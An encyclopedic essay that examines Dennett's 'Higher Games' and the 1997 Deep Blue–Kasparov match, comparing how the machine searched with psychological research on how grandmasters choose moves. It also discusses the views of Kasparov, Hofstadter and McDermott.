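# Daniel Dennett's "Higher Games" (2007) and the meaning of Deep Blue's win over Kasparov

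## The 1997 match and the argument of Dennett's essay

In May 1997, IBM's chess supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. It was the first computer to win a match against a reigning world champion. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed the result in "Higher Games" (2007), a short essay in MIT Technology Review. Many commentators had said that Deep Blue won by "brute force", searching through positions in a way that has nothing to do with how a person thinks. Dennett replied that Kasparov's brain must also get its results by mechanical search, and that nobody had any evidence of a deep difference between the two.

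### The match

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4 to 2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. For the rematch, IBM offered $700,000 to the winner and $400,000 to the loser, according to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), a thesis on the match and its aftermath. A win earned one point, and a draw earned each side half a point.

Kasparov won the first game and planned to keep playing in an "anticomputer" style, preparing slow attacks behind a wall of pawns, because programs of the time handled open threats well and long plans badly. This style stopped working in game two. Kasparov offered a pawn that he expected Deep Blue to take, but it ignored the pawn and continued its own attack, and Kasparov eventually resigned. The final position was a draw. Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World* that neither player found the saving line, which ended in an endless series of checks,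 and that a fan following the game on the Internet pointed it out. Kasparov then tried to win each of the next three games but drew them all, which left the score level.

The last game took 19 moves and about an hour. Kasparov went into a risky opening, Deep Blue gave up a piece for a violent attack, and the machine won the match 3.5 to 2.5. Chabris calls the losing move a mental slip, in which Kasparov played one prepared move in place of another, and says that Kasparov's spokesman confirmed this. But according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Kasparov chose the move knowing that it could provoke the sacrifice. In the New York Times article *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, Weber (1997) quoted Kasparov as saying, "I lost my fighting spirit." Kasparov also hinted that people had helped the machine in game two, but the official appeals committee and almost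 all independent observers thought the charge unfounded.

### How a chess program chooses a move

A chess program searches a game tree, which consists of the legal moves from the current position, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. Programmers measure the depth of a search in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. If a typical position allows about 30 legal moves, two plies lead to 900 positions and six plies to 30⁶, or roughly 730 million. Following the tree to the end of the game is not feasible. Claude Shannon, the engineer who set out the basic design of such programs in 1950, put the number of possible games at 10¹²⁰ or more. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, use this figure to show why no computer will "solve" chess by counting.

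So the program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a score without searching any further. Shannon's version used the pieces each side had left, the state of the pawns and the number of legal moves. The program then works backwards from the scores using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that each player will choose the move that is best for that player.

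Suppose White can play move A or move B. Black has two replies to B, leading to positions worth 0 and +1 to White. Black will pick the first, so B is worth 0. The program then turns to A and finds that Black's first reply leads to −3. It can stop there, because Black's other replies might be even worse for White but cannot make A worth more than −3, so B is the better move. Skipping branches is called pruning, and here it is safe because it provably cannot change the choice. A program could also reject A at the start because it gives up a queen for a pawn and such moves are usually bad. That saves far more work, but it is a guess, and the program will occasionally reject a queen sacrifice that would have won.

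Shannon described two kinds of program. Type A, usually called brute force, examines every line to a given depth. Type B uses rules of thumb to pick out a few promising lines and follows those further. Shannon expected Type B to do better, since strong human players seem to work that way, and early programmers agreed. Faster hardware then favored Type A. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and was largely a Type A machine, with some Type B elements, such as selective extension (searching some lines deeper than the rest because they look critical). At that speed, according to a 1997 column carried by the Washington Examiner, it considered 36 billion outcomes in the three minutes it took for an average move. Dennett's essay attacks the view, expressed in the same column, that computers do not reason or think but "simply calculate."

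### Dennett, and the quarrel with Dreyfus

Dennett taught philosophy at Tufts University and codirected its Center for Cognitive Studies. In 1988, nine years before the match, *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* described the mind as a gadget. It said that philosophers liked to think the mind either obeys a few deep and elegant laws or escapes laws entirely. Dennett thought the mind was much more likely to be a designed object full of shortcuts and makeshift fixes, because natural selection built it and works by tinkering. Many philosophers found that prospect repugnant, which Dennett attributed more to taste than to argument. Computers were attractive because they offered a first workable idea of how a physical thing could think, which, according to *The Computational Perspective*, even Descartes and Leibniz had lacked. *Daniel Dennett says* (Sherman and Dennett, 1997),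 an interview from the year of the match, discussed whether people should regard themselves as machines. Dennett thought philosophers should help them "get over their anxiety" about it.

On 12 May 1997, the day after the last game, Dennett appeared on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer opposite Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and the best-known philosophical critic of artificial intelligence. Dreyfus granted the achievement but denied that it mattered. He argued that chess is a closed, formal domain, cut off from the rest of life, so a fast enough machine can find good moves by calculating through the possibilities. In his view, everyday life has no set list of possibilities, and people cope with it because they have bodies and emotions and already understand what is relevant. He saw nothing in Deep Blue's win to suggest that computers would come to do the same.

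Dennett accused Dreyfus of moving the goalposts, saying he had once been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus denied saying so. Martin and Williams have since reviewed the record, which mostly supports Dreyfus. The prediction attributed to him goes back to a 1965 report in which he merely noted that an early program had lost to a ten-year-old novice. However, the same report listed chess among "uncomputable games", so Dennett's version had some basis but was exaggerated.

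Dennett made two other points that evening that bear on the later essay. He said that talk of intuition only means that people do not know how something gets done, and that Deep Blue too would seem wonderfully intuitive to anyone who did not know how it worked. He also conceded, largely for Dreyfus's reasons, that chess programming was an offshoot of the more interesting work in artificial intelligence, and pointed instead to Cog, a humanoid robot project at MIT, because Cog had a body. So Dennett was never claiming that Deep Blue had a mind like a person's. Dennett and Dreyfus also argued the matter in the online magazine Slate in 1997, and MIT Press reprinted that exchange as *Did Deep Blue's Win over Kasparov Prove That Artificial Intelligence Has Succeeded?* (2005).

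### The essay's five steps

"Higher Games" starts from the results of the 1997 match and two later ones between a leading player and a machine. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4 to 4 with Deep Fritz in Bahrain in 2002, and Kasparov drew with Deep Junior in New York in 2003. The verdict that computers are the equal of human beings at chess "could hardly be more official", Dennett writes. Anyone who still wants to deny the machines credit has to object to how they play, saying either that they don't play the way people do or that what they do isn't really chess.

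Dennett is wrong to say that the title of world champion now "has to be shared with a machine". As Chabris points out, the 1997 match was not for the title, and Kasparov remained champion after losing it. The New York City Sports Commission did bill the 2003 games as a world championship, with the sanction of the international chess federation, FIDE, and of the computer-game association. But Kramnik had taken Kasparov's title in 2000, and a draw would not have unseated a champion anyway. The error does little damage to Dennett's argument, which depends on equal strength rather than on a title.

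The omission of a third match is odder. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) records that Kramnik, by then the undisputed champion, lost to Deep Fritz 4 to 2 in Bonn between 25 November and 5 December 2006, drawing four games and winning none. Dennett's essay came out about eight months later. Müller (2020), in *Historical riddle*, calls the match the last big one of its kind.

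The Bonn match between Kramnik and Deep Fritz would have helped Dennett. He later writes that "Silicon machines can now play chess better than any protein machines can", which claims more than equality, and a one-point win followed by two drawn matches does not establish it. Bonn comes much closer. Deep Fritz ran on ordinary processors and, by the Chessprogramming wiki's figure, calculated around 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate, so raw speed cannot fully explain its strength. The Washington Times (2006) described the program as "supremely adept" even in the quiet maneuvering positions that Kramnik kept steering for, where computers were supposed to be weak. A critic could also have used the match, because Kramnik lost game two by overlooking a checkmate in one move, and a lapse like that tells us more about human attention than about how well a machine understands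 chess.

Dennett then asks what "really playing chess" would be. The best computer chess, he writes, is almost indistinguishable from the best human chess, except that computers don't know when to accept a draw. They cannot get bored or embarrassed, or worry about losing the respect of other players. In his account, only decisions to offer a draw, accept one or resign involve considerations from outside the game, such as that life is short and other things matter more. Programmers can imitate these decisions with an arbitrary rule, or the machine's handlers can make them.

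The handlers did step in during the 1996 match, when Kasparov offered a draw early in game five. Joseph Hoane, one of Deep Blue's builders, told Scientific American in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that "the draw in game five" had been the only human error. The second game in 1997 fits Dennett's point even better, though the essay doesn't use it. Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's adviser, explained on the NewsHour that Kasparov resigned the drawn position because he assumed a computer playing so well must have calculated everything. Kasparov misjudged both the position and his opponent. Dennett considers differences of this sort peripheral to chess and no reason to deny that the machine is playing it. If anything, they make the machine a fairer opponent, since nobody can intimidate it.

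Dennett's third step is to compare how the two players choose their moves. He says Kasparov's brain is, so far as we know, a "massively parallel search engine" with an outstanding set of techniques for pruning unlikely branches. Deep Blue cannot search the whole tree either, so it too prunes by taking calculated risks. Dennett grants that Kasparov could recognize and ignore huge parts of the tree that Deep Blue had to go through one by one, and that the two search trees no doubt had dramatically different shapes. But he argues that this "did not constitute an entirely different means of choosing a move".

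Both players relied on earlier work. Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analysis in advance, and Kasparov drew on what Dennett estimates to be hundreds of thousands of person-years of chess exploration, passed on to him by coaches, books and other players.

To press this point about borrowed work, Dennett uses Fischer Random chess, a variant that the former champion Bobby Fischer proposed. Players shuffle the back-row pieces before each game, with Black's row mirroring White's, one bishop on each color of square and the king somewhere between the rooks. There are 16 ways to place the bishops, then 6 for the queen and 10 for the knights, and the king and rooks fill the last three squares in a fixed order, which makes 960 starting positions. The ordinary one would turn up about once in a thousand games, so memorized openings would lose nearly all their value. Grandmasters, like computers,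 rely on a great deal of stored knowledge. Dennett says it is far from clear whether the change would favor people or computers, and that it depends on which of them leans more heavily on what is in effect rote memory.

In the fourth step, Dennett turns to neurons and asks, "After all, what do neurons know about chess?" A single neuron doesn't understand chess, so whatever it contributes to Kasparov's move must be brute force "of one sort or another". Dennett first used "brute force" to mean examining very many positions with little selection, but he now uses it for any mechanical work by parts that understand nothing. He sees that this may look like assuming the conclusion, and replies that the work has to get done somehow and that nobody has ever spelled out a way of doing it other than computation. "Insight" and "intuition" don't describe a rival method, because they only mean that Kasparov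 cannot say how the good moves come to him.

Dennett's conclusion from this is more cautious than his earlier claim. He first says it is "simply not so" that Deep Blue's search was entirely unlike what Kasparov did. Here he says that since nobody knows how Kasparov's brain works, "there is not yet any evidence at all" that the two methods are so very unlike. This only puts the burden of proof on whoever says "of course" people play differently, so it could be right even if the earlier claim about Kasparov's brain turned out to be false.

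Dennett's fifth step is to suggest that people are so sure because of wishful thinking or fear. His example is a New York Times editorial, "Mind over Matter", the only opposing view the essay quotes. The editorial said that people prefer to believe something sets them apart from their machines, and suggested courage, creativity, intuition, consciousness, a sense of beauty or of right and wrong, and "the ability to be intimidated by Deep Blue". It added that nobody knows whether such things are beyond machines in the very long run, "but it is nice to think that ..." Dennett asks why that is nice, and why not hope instead that people might build "brainchildren" more wonderful than their biological children. He attributes the editorial's wish to a picture of the mind as an immaterial soul, or as the product of some "wonder tissue" that does no computing, and to a worry that mere protein machines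 could not be responsible, lovable or valuable. He ends by saying that people who worry about this have a shallow appreciation of what machines with trillions of moving parts can do.

The editorial appeared on 10 May 1997, the day before the last game, when the score was level, so its writers were not explaining away a defeat. They admitted that they were saying what they would like to be true, which makes them a good example of the wish Dennett describes. The lines Dennett quotes include nothing about how Deep Blue or Kasparov chose a move.

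## Whether Deep Blue and Kasparov chose moves in similar ways

Much of what Dennett says about the two players can be checked. Deep Blue's builders had described the machine in detail several years before his essay, and psychologists had been studying chess players since the 1890s, but he cites neither the builders' description nor the psychologists' research.

### How Deep Blue searched

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001) describes a machine with three layers. A master processor searched the top of the game tree and passed the resulting positions to 29 other processors. These searched a few levels further and passed their own positions to 480 custom chess chips, which searched the last few levels. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, the system averaged 126 million positions a second. It searched about 100 million a second in sharp tactical positions and 200 million, the familiar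 figure, in quiet ones.

At its average speed, Deep Blue could examine about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ positions in three minutes. In that time it typically searched about 12 plies deep at full width, following every legal move to that depth except where pruning was safe. If each middlegame position allows 35 moves, there are 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸, lines of 12 plies. That is 150 million times as many as the machine could examine in three minutes, and examining them all would have taken about 850 years.

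Safe pruning, which programmers call alpha-beta, closed the gap. Suppose the program always examines the best move first. To show that its chosen move is worth at least a certain score, it must examine every reply by the opponent but only one answer to each, which takes about 35⁶ lines over 12 plies. To show that no other move is worth more, it must examine all of its own alternatives but only one good reply to each, which takes about another 35⁶ lines. The total is 3.7 × 10⁹ lines, roughly a sixth of what Deep Blue could examine.

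The best move isn't known before the search, so a chess program has to guess which moves to examine first. Deep Blue's chips examined captures first, starting with low-value pieces taking valuable ones, and then the remaining moves, starting with the most central. A poor order slowed the search but could not change its result.

Deep Blue used part of the remaining time for selective extensions, which searched some lines more deeply than others. The team wanted this uneven search because a strong player, Mike Valvo, had beaten their earlier machine, Deep Thought, in a correspondence match, clearly by looking further ahead than it did. When one side made a threat and the other had only one good reply, the program gave that forcing pair of moves credit toward extra depth. One pair didn't earn enough to extend the search, but once a line had collected enough credit, the program searched it further.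 Without such a limit, the search would never have finished.

### Dennett's description of the machine

Dennett says that Deep Blue "prunes its search trees by taking calculated risks". This is mostly wrong, since its alpha-beta pruning takes no risks. Campbell and colleagues considered null-move pruning, in which the program lets one side skip a turn and drops the branch if that side is still doing well enough. This saves a lot of work but goes wrong in positions where having to move is a disadvantage. They left it out because they thought there was too little evidence for it. They did include a "no progress" rule for cutting off unproductive lines, but it had a limited effect.

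Dennett's sentence fits some older programs better. *Computer Chess and Search* describes how Blitz, the forerunner of the 1983 computer champion Cray Blitz, originally discarded some moves in every position. The time saved was often not worth the risk, and its programmers dropped the practice when they got a faster computer.

Dennett is right that Deep Blue took risks, but they came from where it stopped searching and hardly at all from which moves it ignored. Its builders estimated that the selective extensions, which searched forcing lines more deeply, reduced the full-width search by about two plies, so the machine could miss a quiet move just beyond its horizon. It also skipped the full evaluation of a position when a quick estimate seemed good enough. Like any chess program, it stopped well short of the end of the game and relied on its scores for the positions it reached.

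Dennett also overstates Deep Blue's ability to reuse its own work. He writes that when its search had closed off "a type of avenue" that it could recognize, it could reuse that research "just like Kasparov". Deep Blue did keep a table of positions it had already searched, which helped because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. But only the software part of the search had this table, not the chips, and it recognized only repeated positions, not types of position. The blogger nnyhav gives a good example in *Daniel Dennett exceeds his competence*. If a meaningless pawn is added to a position, a person sees the similarity, while the computer starts its analysis again.

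Dennett is right that Deep Blue's general chess knowledge came from people. Its evaluation function recognized about 8,000 features, such as trapped pieces, weak pawns and the safety of the king. The 1996 version had about 6,400, and the team added many of the new ones after seeing what went wrong in the games Kasparov won that year and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They spent most of the time between the two matches on this work. According to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), they also changed the weights of features between games in 1997. For openings, Deep Blue had an "extended book" built from 700,000 games, which gave a bonus to moves that strong players had favored. Dennett's remark that both players "often" had their risks "precalculated" is, if anything, an understatement for Deep Blue.

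nnyhav thinks it matters whether a player's rules of thumb are "imposed or self-generated". Kasparov learned a great deal from coaches and books, but he also drew his own lessons from games. Deep Blue could not add a feature to its own evaluation function.

Dennett's claim that computers don't know when to accept a draw needs only a small correction. Deep Blue's evaluation included a "contempt" table, which set whether Deep Blue scored a draw as better or worse than an even game, and by how much. The program could therefore steer toward or away from repeating moves. This is still the kind of arbitrary rule Dennett had in mind, because the number had nothing to do with fatigue or other commitments.

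### How chess players choose a move

The best-known evidence about how human players choose moves comes from *Thought and Choice in Chess* by de Groot (1978), a Dutch psychologist and tournament player. Between 1938 and 1943, he showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. His subjects included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, and his main statistics cover 43 sessions.

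The masters chose better moves, as de Groot had expected, but contrary to his expectations they didn't calculate more deeply. They differed from weaker players in which moves they considered. In one position, the winning move gave up a strong attacking bishop for a knight. Many of the weaker players never mentioned it, while the grandmasters played it after a few short lines, without working out the forced win that followed.

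De Groot also showed 14 positions to four players, usually for two to seven seconds, and asked them to reconstruct each one from memory. A grandmaster and a master each scored 93 percent, an expert 68 percent and a weaker player 51 percent. In that short time, the two strongest players had often judged the position and sometimes found a good move as well. De Groot writes that such moves "pop up of their own accord".

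Four people is a small sample, but later work supports the result. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon compared a master, a good amateur and a beginner. The master remembered far more of a real position after five seconds, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random, so the skill depended on familiarity with chess rather than a better general memory. Chase and Simon proposed that masters see a board as a few "chunks", which are familiar groups of pieces, and that each chunk brings possible moves to mind. In *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), Gobet and Simon tested more masters and found that they used much larger chunks than the single master of 1973. They extended the theory to include templates, which are large structures in long-term memory that hold much of a position.

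Some evidence about Kasparov himself comes from matches in which he played national teams of four to eight players simultaneously. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that he played only slightly worse than in tournaments, despite having much less time for each move. They concluded that he relied mainly on recognition, since he had little time to look ahead. Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, added four more matches and put Kasparov's median performance at 2682 Elo, compared with a tournament rating of roughly 2700 to 2800 in those years.

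Chabris and a fellow psychologist, Eliot Hearst, disputed this. They used a computer to count blunders by the same grandmasters at different speeds and found 5.02 per thousand moves in normal games and 6.85 in rapid ones. Gobet replied that the players made only 36.5 percent more blunders with less than a sixth of the time, and that a player who depended on search should have suffered more. This doesn't quite follow, because a pure searching machine might not get dramatically worse either. In an alpha-beta search with good move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work by about the square root of 35, or roughly six, so a machine with a sixth of the time would lose about one ply out of twelve.

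The number of lines that people examine is better evidence. In de Groot's sessions, even grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred lines before choosing a move. If each line ran to ten positions, that would be a thousand positions, compared with Deep Blue's 23 billion.

This count includes only the positions that players know they are considering. Ericsson and Simon (1998) argue that people can, under some conditions, think aloud without changing the course of their thoughts. This supports using de Groot's transcripts as a record of conscious thought, but the transcripts don't show how a good move came to mind. De Groot himself thought chess thinking was typically nonverbal.

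Kramnik's missed checkmate in Bonn suggests that a grandmaster's brain does not unconsciously run something like Deep Blue's search. A full-width search of two plies, or about 1,200 positions, would have found the checkmate. If Kramnik's brain was searching exhaustively to even that depth, the result did not affect his decision. A narrower unconscious search is much harder to rule out.

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, fitted a computer model to people's moves in a simpler game than chess, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The model scores positions by the patterns on the board, searches forward along the most promising line and prunes moves that look bad. It also overlooks patterns at random, as an inattentive person would. Fitted to 40 people who played each other, the model predicted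 41 percent of the moves the team had held back for testing. In a separate experiment with ten players, the squares in the model's search roughly matched where the players looked. Versions without a search tree predicted people's choices less well.

In another experiment, 30 people practiced over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and fewer lapses of attention for 46. Planning also deepened with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app. The estimated depth was four to six moves, more than players reported. The difference could reflect unconscious planning, but the model could also be overestimating depth, because it often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. A version that stops earlier gives lower estimates.

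This seems to conflict with de Groot, who found that masters searched no deeper than weaker players. But his weaker players were already experienced, while most people in the newer experiments were learning the game. Gobet describes a computer model of chess thinking in which depth rises with skill along a power curve, so gains would be rapid for beginners and small near the top. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, still treat the balance between recognition and search as open to debate.

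### Whether the argument holds

Dennett's claim that Deep Blue's method was not "entirely unlike" Kasparov's still holds. People look ahead, judge the positions they reach and abandon lines that seem bad. The four-in-a-row model, published 16 years after the essay, is close to his picture of a search engine with good pruning. De Groot's players also returned to the same line several times and followed it further each time, a bit like Deep Blue, which searched the tree to a small depth and then started again one ply deeper.

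However, almost any two ways of choosing a chess move are "not entirely unlike" each other, so this claim isn't enough to show that the critics had no case. For that, Dennett relies on his claim that there was no evidence yet of a deep difference. This sounds more cautious, but it is much easier to refute, since one good piece of evidence is enough. Apart from the 2023 experiments, all the evidence above was in print when Dennett wrote. As nnyhav points out, we can know that two methods differ even if we can specify little about one of them. Dennett himself had granted that the two search trees no doubt differed dramatically in shape.

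Dennett's point about neurons doesn't show that Deep Blue and Kasparov chose moves in similar ways. Two programs can sort the same list of names by different methods. One keeps swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order, while the other splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Both run on mindless transistors, but the first is far slower on a long list. Similarly, mindless neurons could carry out a search of a thousand positions or of a billion. The critics who spoke of brute force meant the number of positions searched. If the term covers whatever neurons do, it covers every physical process, and calling both players brute-force machines doesn't describe how they play chess. The neuron argument does work against people who think that Kasparov's insight involved no mechanism at all, and Dennett was also arguing against some of them.

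The computer scientist Drew McDermott had already made a better version of the argument three days after the match, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). He tends to agree that grandmasters don't search the way Deep Blue does, and he asks us to suppose that most of their skill comes from comparing the current position with 10,000 others they have studied. We call this insight in a person, because the right position "just occurs to them", but a computer doing the same thing would look as blind as Deep Blue, because we could watch it check the 10,000 positions one after another. Any real explanation of intelligence has to end in steps that are not intelligent, so finding such steps in a machine doesn't show that it lacks intelligence.

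McDermott's argument is safer than Dennett's because it doesn't depend on any similarity between the two players. The research on chunks only makes his example more realistic. When people deny that grandmasters examine 200 million move sequences a second, he also asks "How do you know?" and warns that introspection is a poor guide to thinking. That is a fair reply to someone who relies on introspection alone, but Kramnik's missed mate is evidence that doesn't come from introspection.

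Dennett calls Deep Blue only "a little bit" intelligent, because it had a tremendous amount of knowledge about one very narrow subject and couldn't even hold a conversation about the game it had just won. A critic could therefore still argue that the difference in method matters, if the human method is part of what lets a grandmaster explain a game or teach it.

### Programs that search less

Later programs made the contrast between search and insight harder to draw. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network picks out promising moves and estimates which side is winning, and a search then explores those moves. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, roughly a two-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined about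 60 million, but AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match between them. Nnyhav's objection also doesn't apply to AlphaZero, because nobody imposed its rules of thumb.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to choose moves without searching during play. It learned from ten million games, using Stockfish's scores for the positions and moves. The network rates each legal move without looking at any replies, and it reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games. Stockfish had done the calculation in advance, by searching to produce those scores. Dennett made a similar point about the risks that Kasparov and Deep Blue took, saying that the calculation behind them had been done in advance.

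People can learn from these networks too. Lisa Schut and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero and shown examples to four top grandmasters, who then did better on similar positions.

A network that chooses a move without an explicit search may still be looking ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. On a set of difficult puzzles, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 percent accuracy, before it had played anything. So at least one machine's "intuition" includes some calculation of future moves, as Dennett suspected Kasparov's did, though nobody has yet been able to examine a grandmaster's brain in the same detail.

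## How Kasparov, Hofstadter and Searle read the match

Kasparov, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher John Searle all came to think Deep Blue could win at chess without anything like human intelligence, but for different reasons. Only Kasparov based this view mainly on how the machine chose its moves, the subject of Dennett's essay in MIT Technology Review. The essay does not name Hofstadter or Searle, and Dennett's fullest answer to Searle dates from 1982.

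### Kasparov and the reasons for a move

Kasparov first thought he had met an intelligent machine on 10 February 1996, in the opening game of the Philadelphia match. He wrote in Time that year that Deep Blue, playing White, pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. Taking it would break up his own pawns and open the board while his king was somewhat exposed. He might have played the move himself, because his instincts told him White would probably win the pawn back and stand better. He didn't believe a computer could judge such things, and he sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table".

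Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it won the pawn back, so for the machine there was no sacrifice. He then asked whether a computer that makes the move he would make, but "for completely different reasons", has made an intelligent move, and whether the intelligence of an action depends on who takes it. He left both questions open.

Dennett has a good reply, which is that the reasons weren't completely different. Both players expected White to get the pawn back, but Kasparov estimated this from the look of the position and Deep Blue calculated it. Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the research on chunks, held a similar view at the time. In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a February 1996 New York Times report in The Spokesman-Review, he argued that human thought consists of recognition and selective search. He said Deep Blue combined selectivity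 with brute force in a different ratio from people, and that he "would call what Deep Blue does thinking".

The rest of the 1996 match supports Kasparov, though. A player's reasons matter because they affect what the player does in the next position. In one game Kasparov slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. A person would have judged the change meaningless, but Deep Blue could not match the position to its database, started calculating and found no good plan. For the last five games Kasparov tried to give the machine nothing concrete to calculate toward, and it played without a clear plan. This counts against Dennett's remark that the best computer chess is almost indistinguishable from the best human chess, at least for the 1996 machine. Kasparov decided that he had seen a weird and inflexible kind of intelligence and had "a few years left", but Deep Blue beat him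 fifteen months later.

In 1997, Deep Blue's decision to ignore a pawn in game two again looked human to Kasparov, and he suspected that a person had intervened. IBM would not give him the machine's logs during the match. McDermott defends the refusal, arguing that chess masters can understand such logs, so handing them over would have been like bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his seconds. IBM shut the project down after the match, which ended Kasparov's hopes of a rematch.

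GBH's *Garry Kasparov and the Game of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes Kasparov as bitter at first and warmer about his place in history twenty years later. In *Deep Thinking* (2017), he accepted that there had been no cheating. His earlier suspicion is mild evidence for Dennett's view, since the world champion had taken a machine's play for a person's.

Kasparov gave his best-known verdict in a 2010 article in The New York Review of Books, where he wrote that Deep Blue was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent", adding that losing to a $10 million alarm clock hadn't made him feel any better. He gave the credit to IBM's engineers. He also rejected the old assumption that skill at chess is a sign of general intelligence, in people or machines. The alarm clock is a poor comparison because, unlike Deep Blue, it doesn't weigh one option against another.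 McDermott's description of Deep Blue as a "little bit" intelligent seems more accurate.

The same article has better evidence about method, and it supports both sides. In 1998 Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each could consult a computer during the game. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they tied 3–3. Kasparov thought the computers had canceled out his advantage in calculating tactics. One short match proves little, but if he was right, a good part of his advantage over another leading grandmaster came from calculation, as Dennett would expect.

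In 2005, the website Playchess.com held a tournament open to any mixture of people and programs. Strong players with ordinary laptops outplayed Hydra, a chess supercomputer like Deep Blue, and two amateurs running three computers won the event. If people and programs found moves in much the same way, adding a person to a program should have helped less. Kasparov's article came out after Dennett's essay, but the tournament took place two years before the essay.

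*Deep Thinking* goes further and argues that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, not just in degree. In 2026, the Washington Post's Damir Marusic asked Kasparov whether recent progress had changed his mind. Kasparov answered that the previous six months had made him feel increasingly that he was right. Skai.gr published the interview in Greek on 1 July as *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026), and Friedel (2026) published English excerpts in August in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*.

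His main evidence was Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and computation are fairly easy for machines, while things a toddler does effortlessly, such as walking, recognizing a face or picking up an object, are hard. This is a weak argument for a difference in kind, because what is hard for machines mostly reflects the current state of engineering. Phones, for example, have recognized faces for years.

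Kasparov also said that he had no final answer to what intelligence is, and that the people who predict superintelligence don't have one either. Without such an answer, it is harder to be sure that there are two kinds of intelligence. Dennett made much the same complaint about his opponents.

By September, Kasparov was describing the loss in a way that avoids the question of whether the machine was intelligent. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) calls himself the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose a job to a machine.

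### Hofstadter and what chess requires

Hofstadter's reading of the match started from his own failed prediction. At the end of the chapter on the prospects of artificial intelligence in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence and a temperament to match, and might turn down a game because it was "bored with chess" and would rather talk about poetry. His reason was that real intelligence needs the ability to "jump out of the system", meaning to stop following a procedure and look at it from outside.

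Deep Blue had no such ability. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, observed after the 1996 match that it could not explain what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis called Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved". He still thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and finding the machine's weaknesses. Kasparov's loss in 1997 undermined that example, but Davis had already written that a reasoner who can abstract would remain far more adaptable even if a later program could withstand such tactics.

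Deep Blue's success supports Dennett's view that boredom is peripheral to chess. A player can reach the top of the game without boredom or the ability to jump out of the system, whatever uses those may have.

Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess by February 1996, when Deep Blue had won one game against Kasparov but lost the match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in a report The Spokesman-Review carried. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. He said music and literature were different because they deal with things such as mortality and joy, and that it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced them at an artistic level.

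McDermott used the same image fifteen months later to argue the opposite. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had compared flying to playing chess and flapping to thinking, so the machine plays without thinking. McDermott instead compared flying to thinking about chess and flapping to the way human brains happen to do it, which means the machine thinks by other means. The image can't settle which of them is right, because that depends on whether "thinking" means a result or one particular way of reaching it.

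Dennett's argument from neurons has no force against Hofstadter, who accepts its premise. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter says he has always maintained that creativity, humor and consciousness emerge from trillions of tiny computational processes in the brain. He thinks such processes have to be organized in the right way, and that Deep Blue's weren't. He also doesn't cling to an immaterial soul, as the people described at the end of "Higher Games" do. He says music and literature require a "soul", but he uses the word for whatever makes a person an "I", without any religious meaning.

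"Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Hofstadter said in a 2013 profile in The Atlantic. He denied that it tells us anything about how people play or how Kasparov understands a chessboard. Research on human players supports his view, since almost everything known about their methods comes from experiments on people. But Hofstadter did learn from Deep Blue that the human method of playing chess isn't necessary to play at that level.

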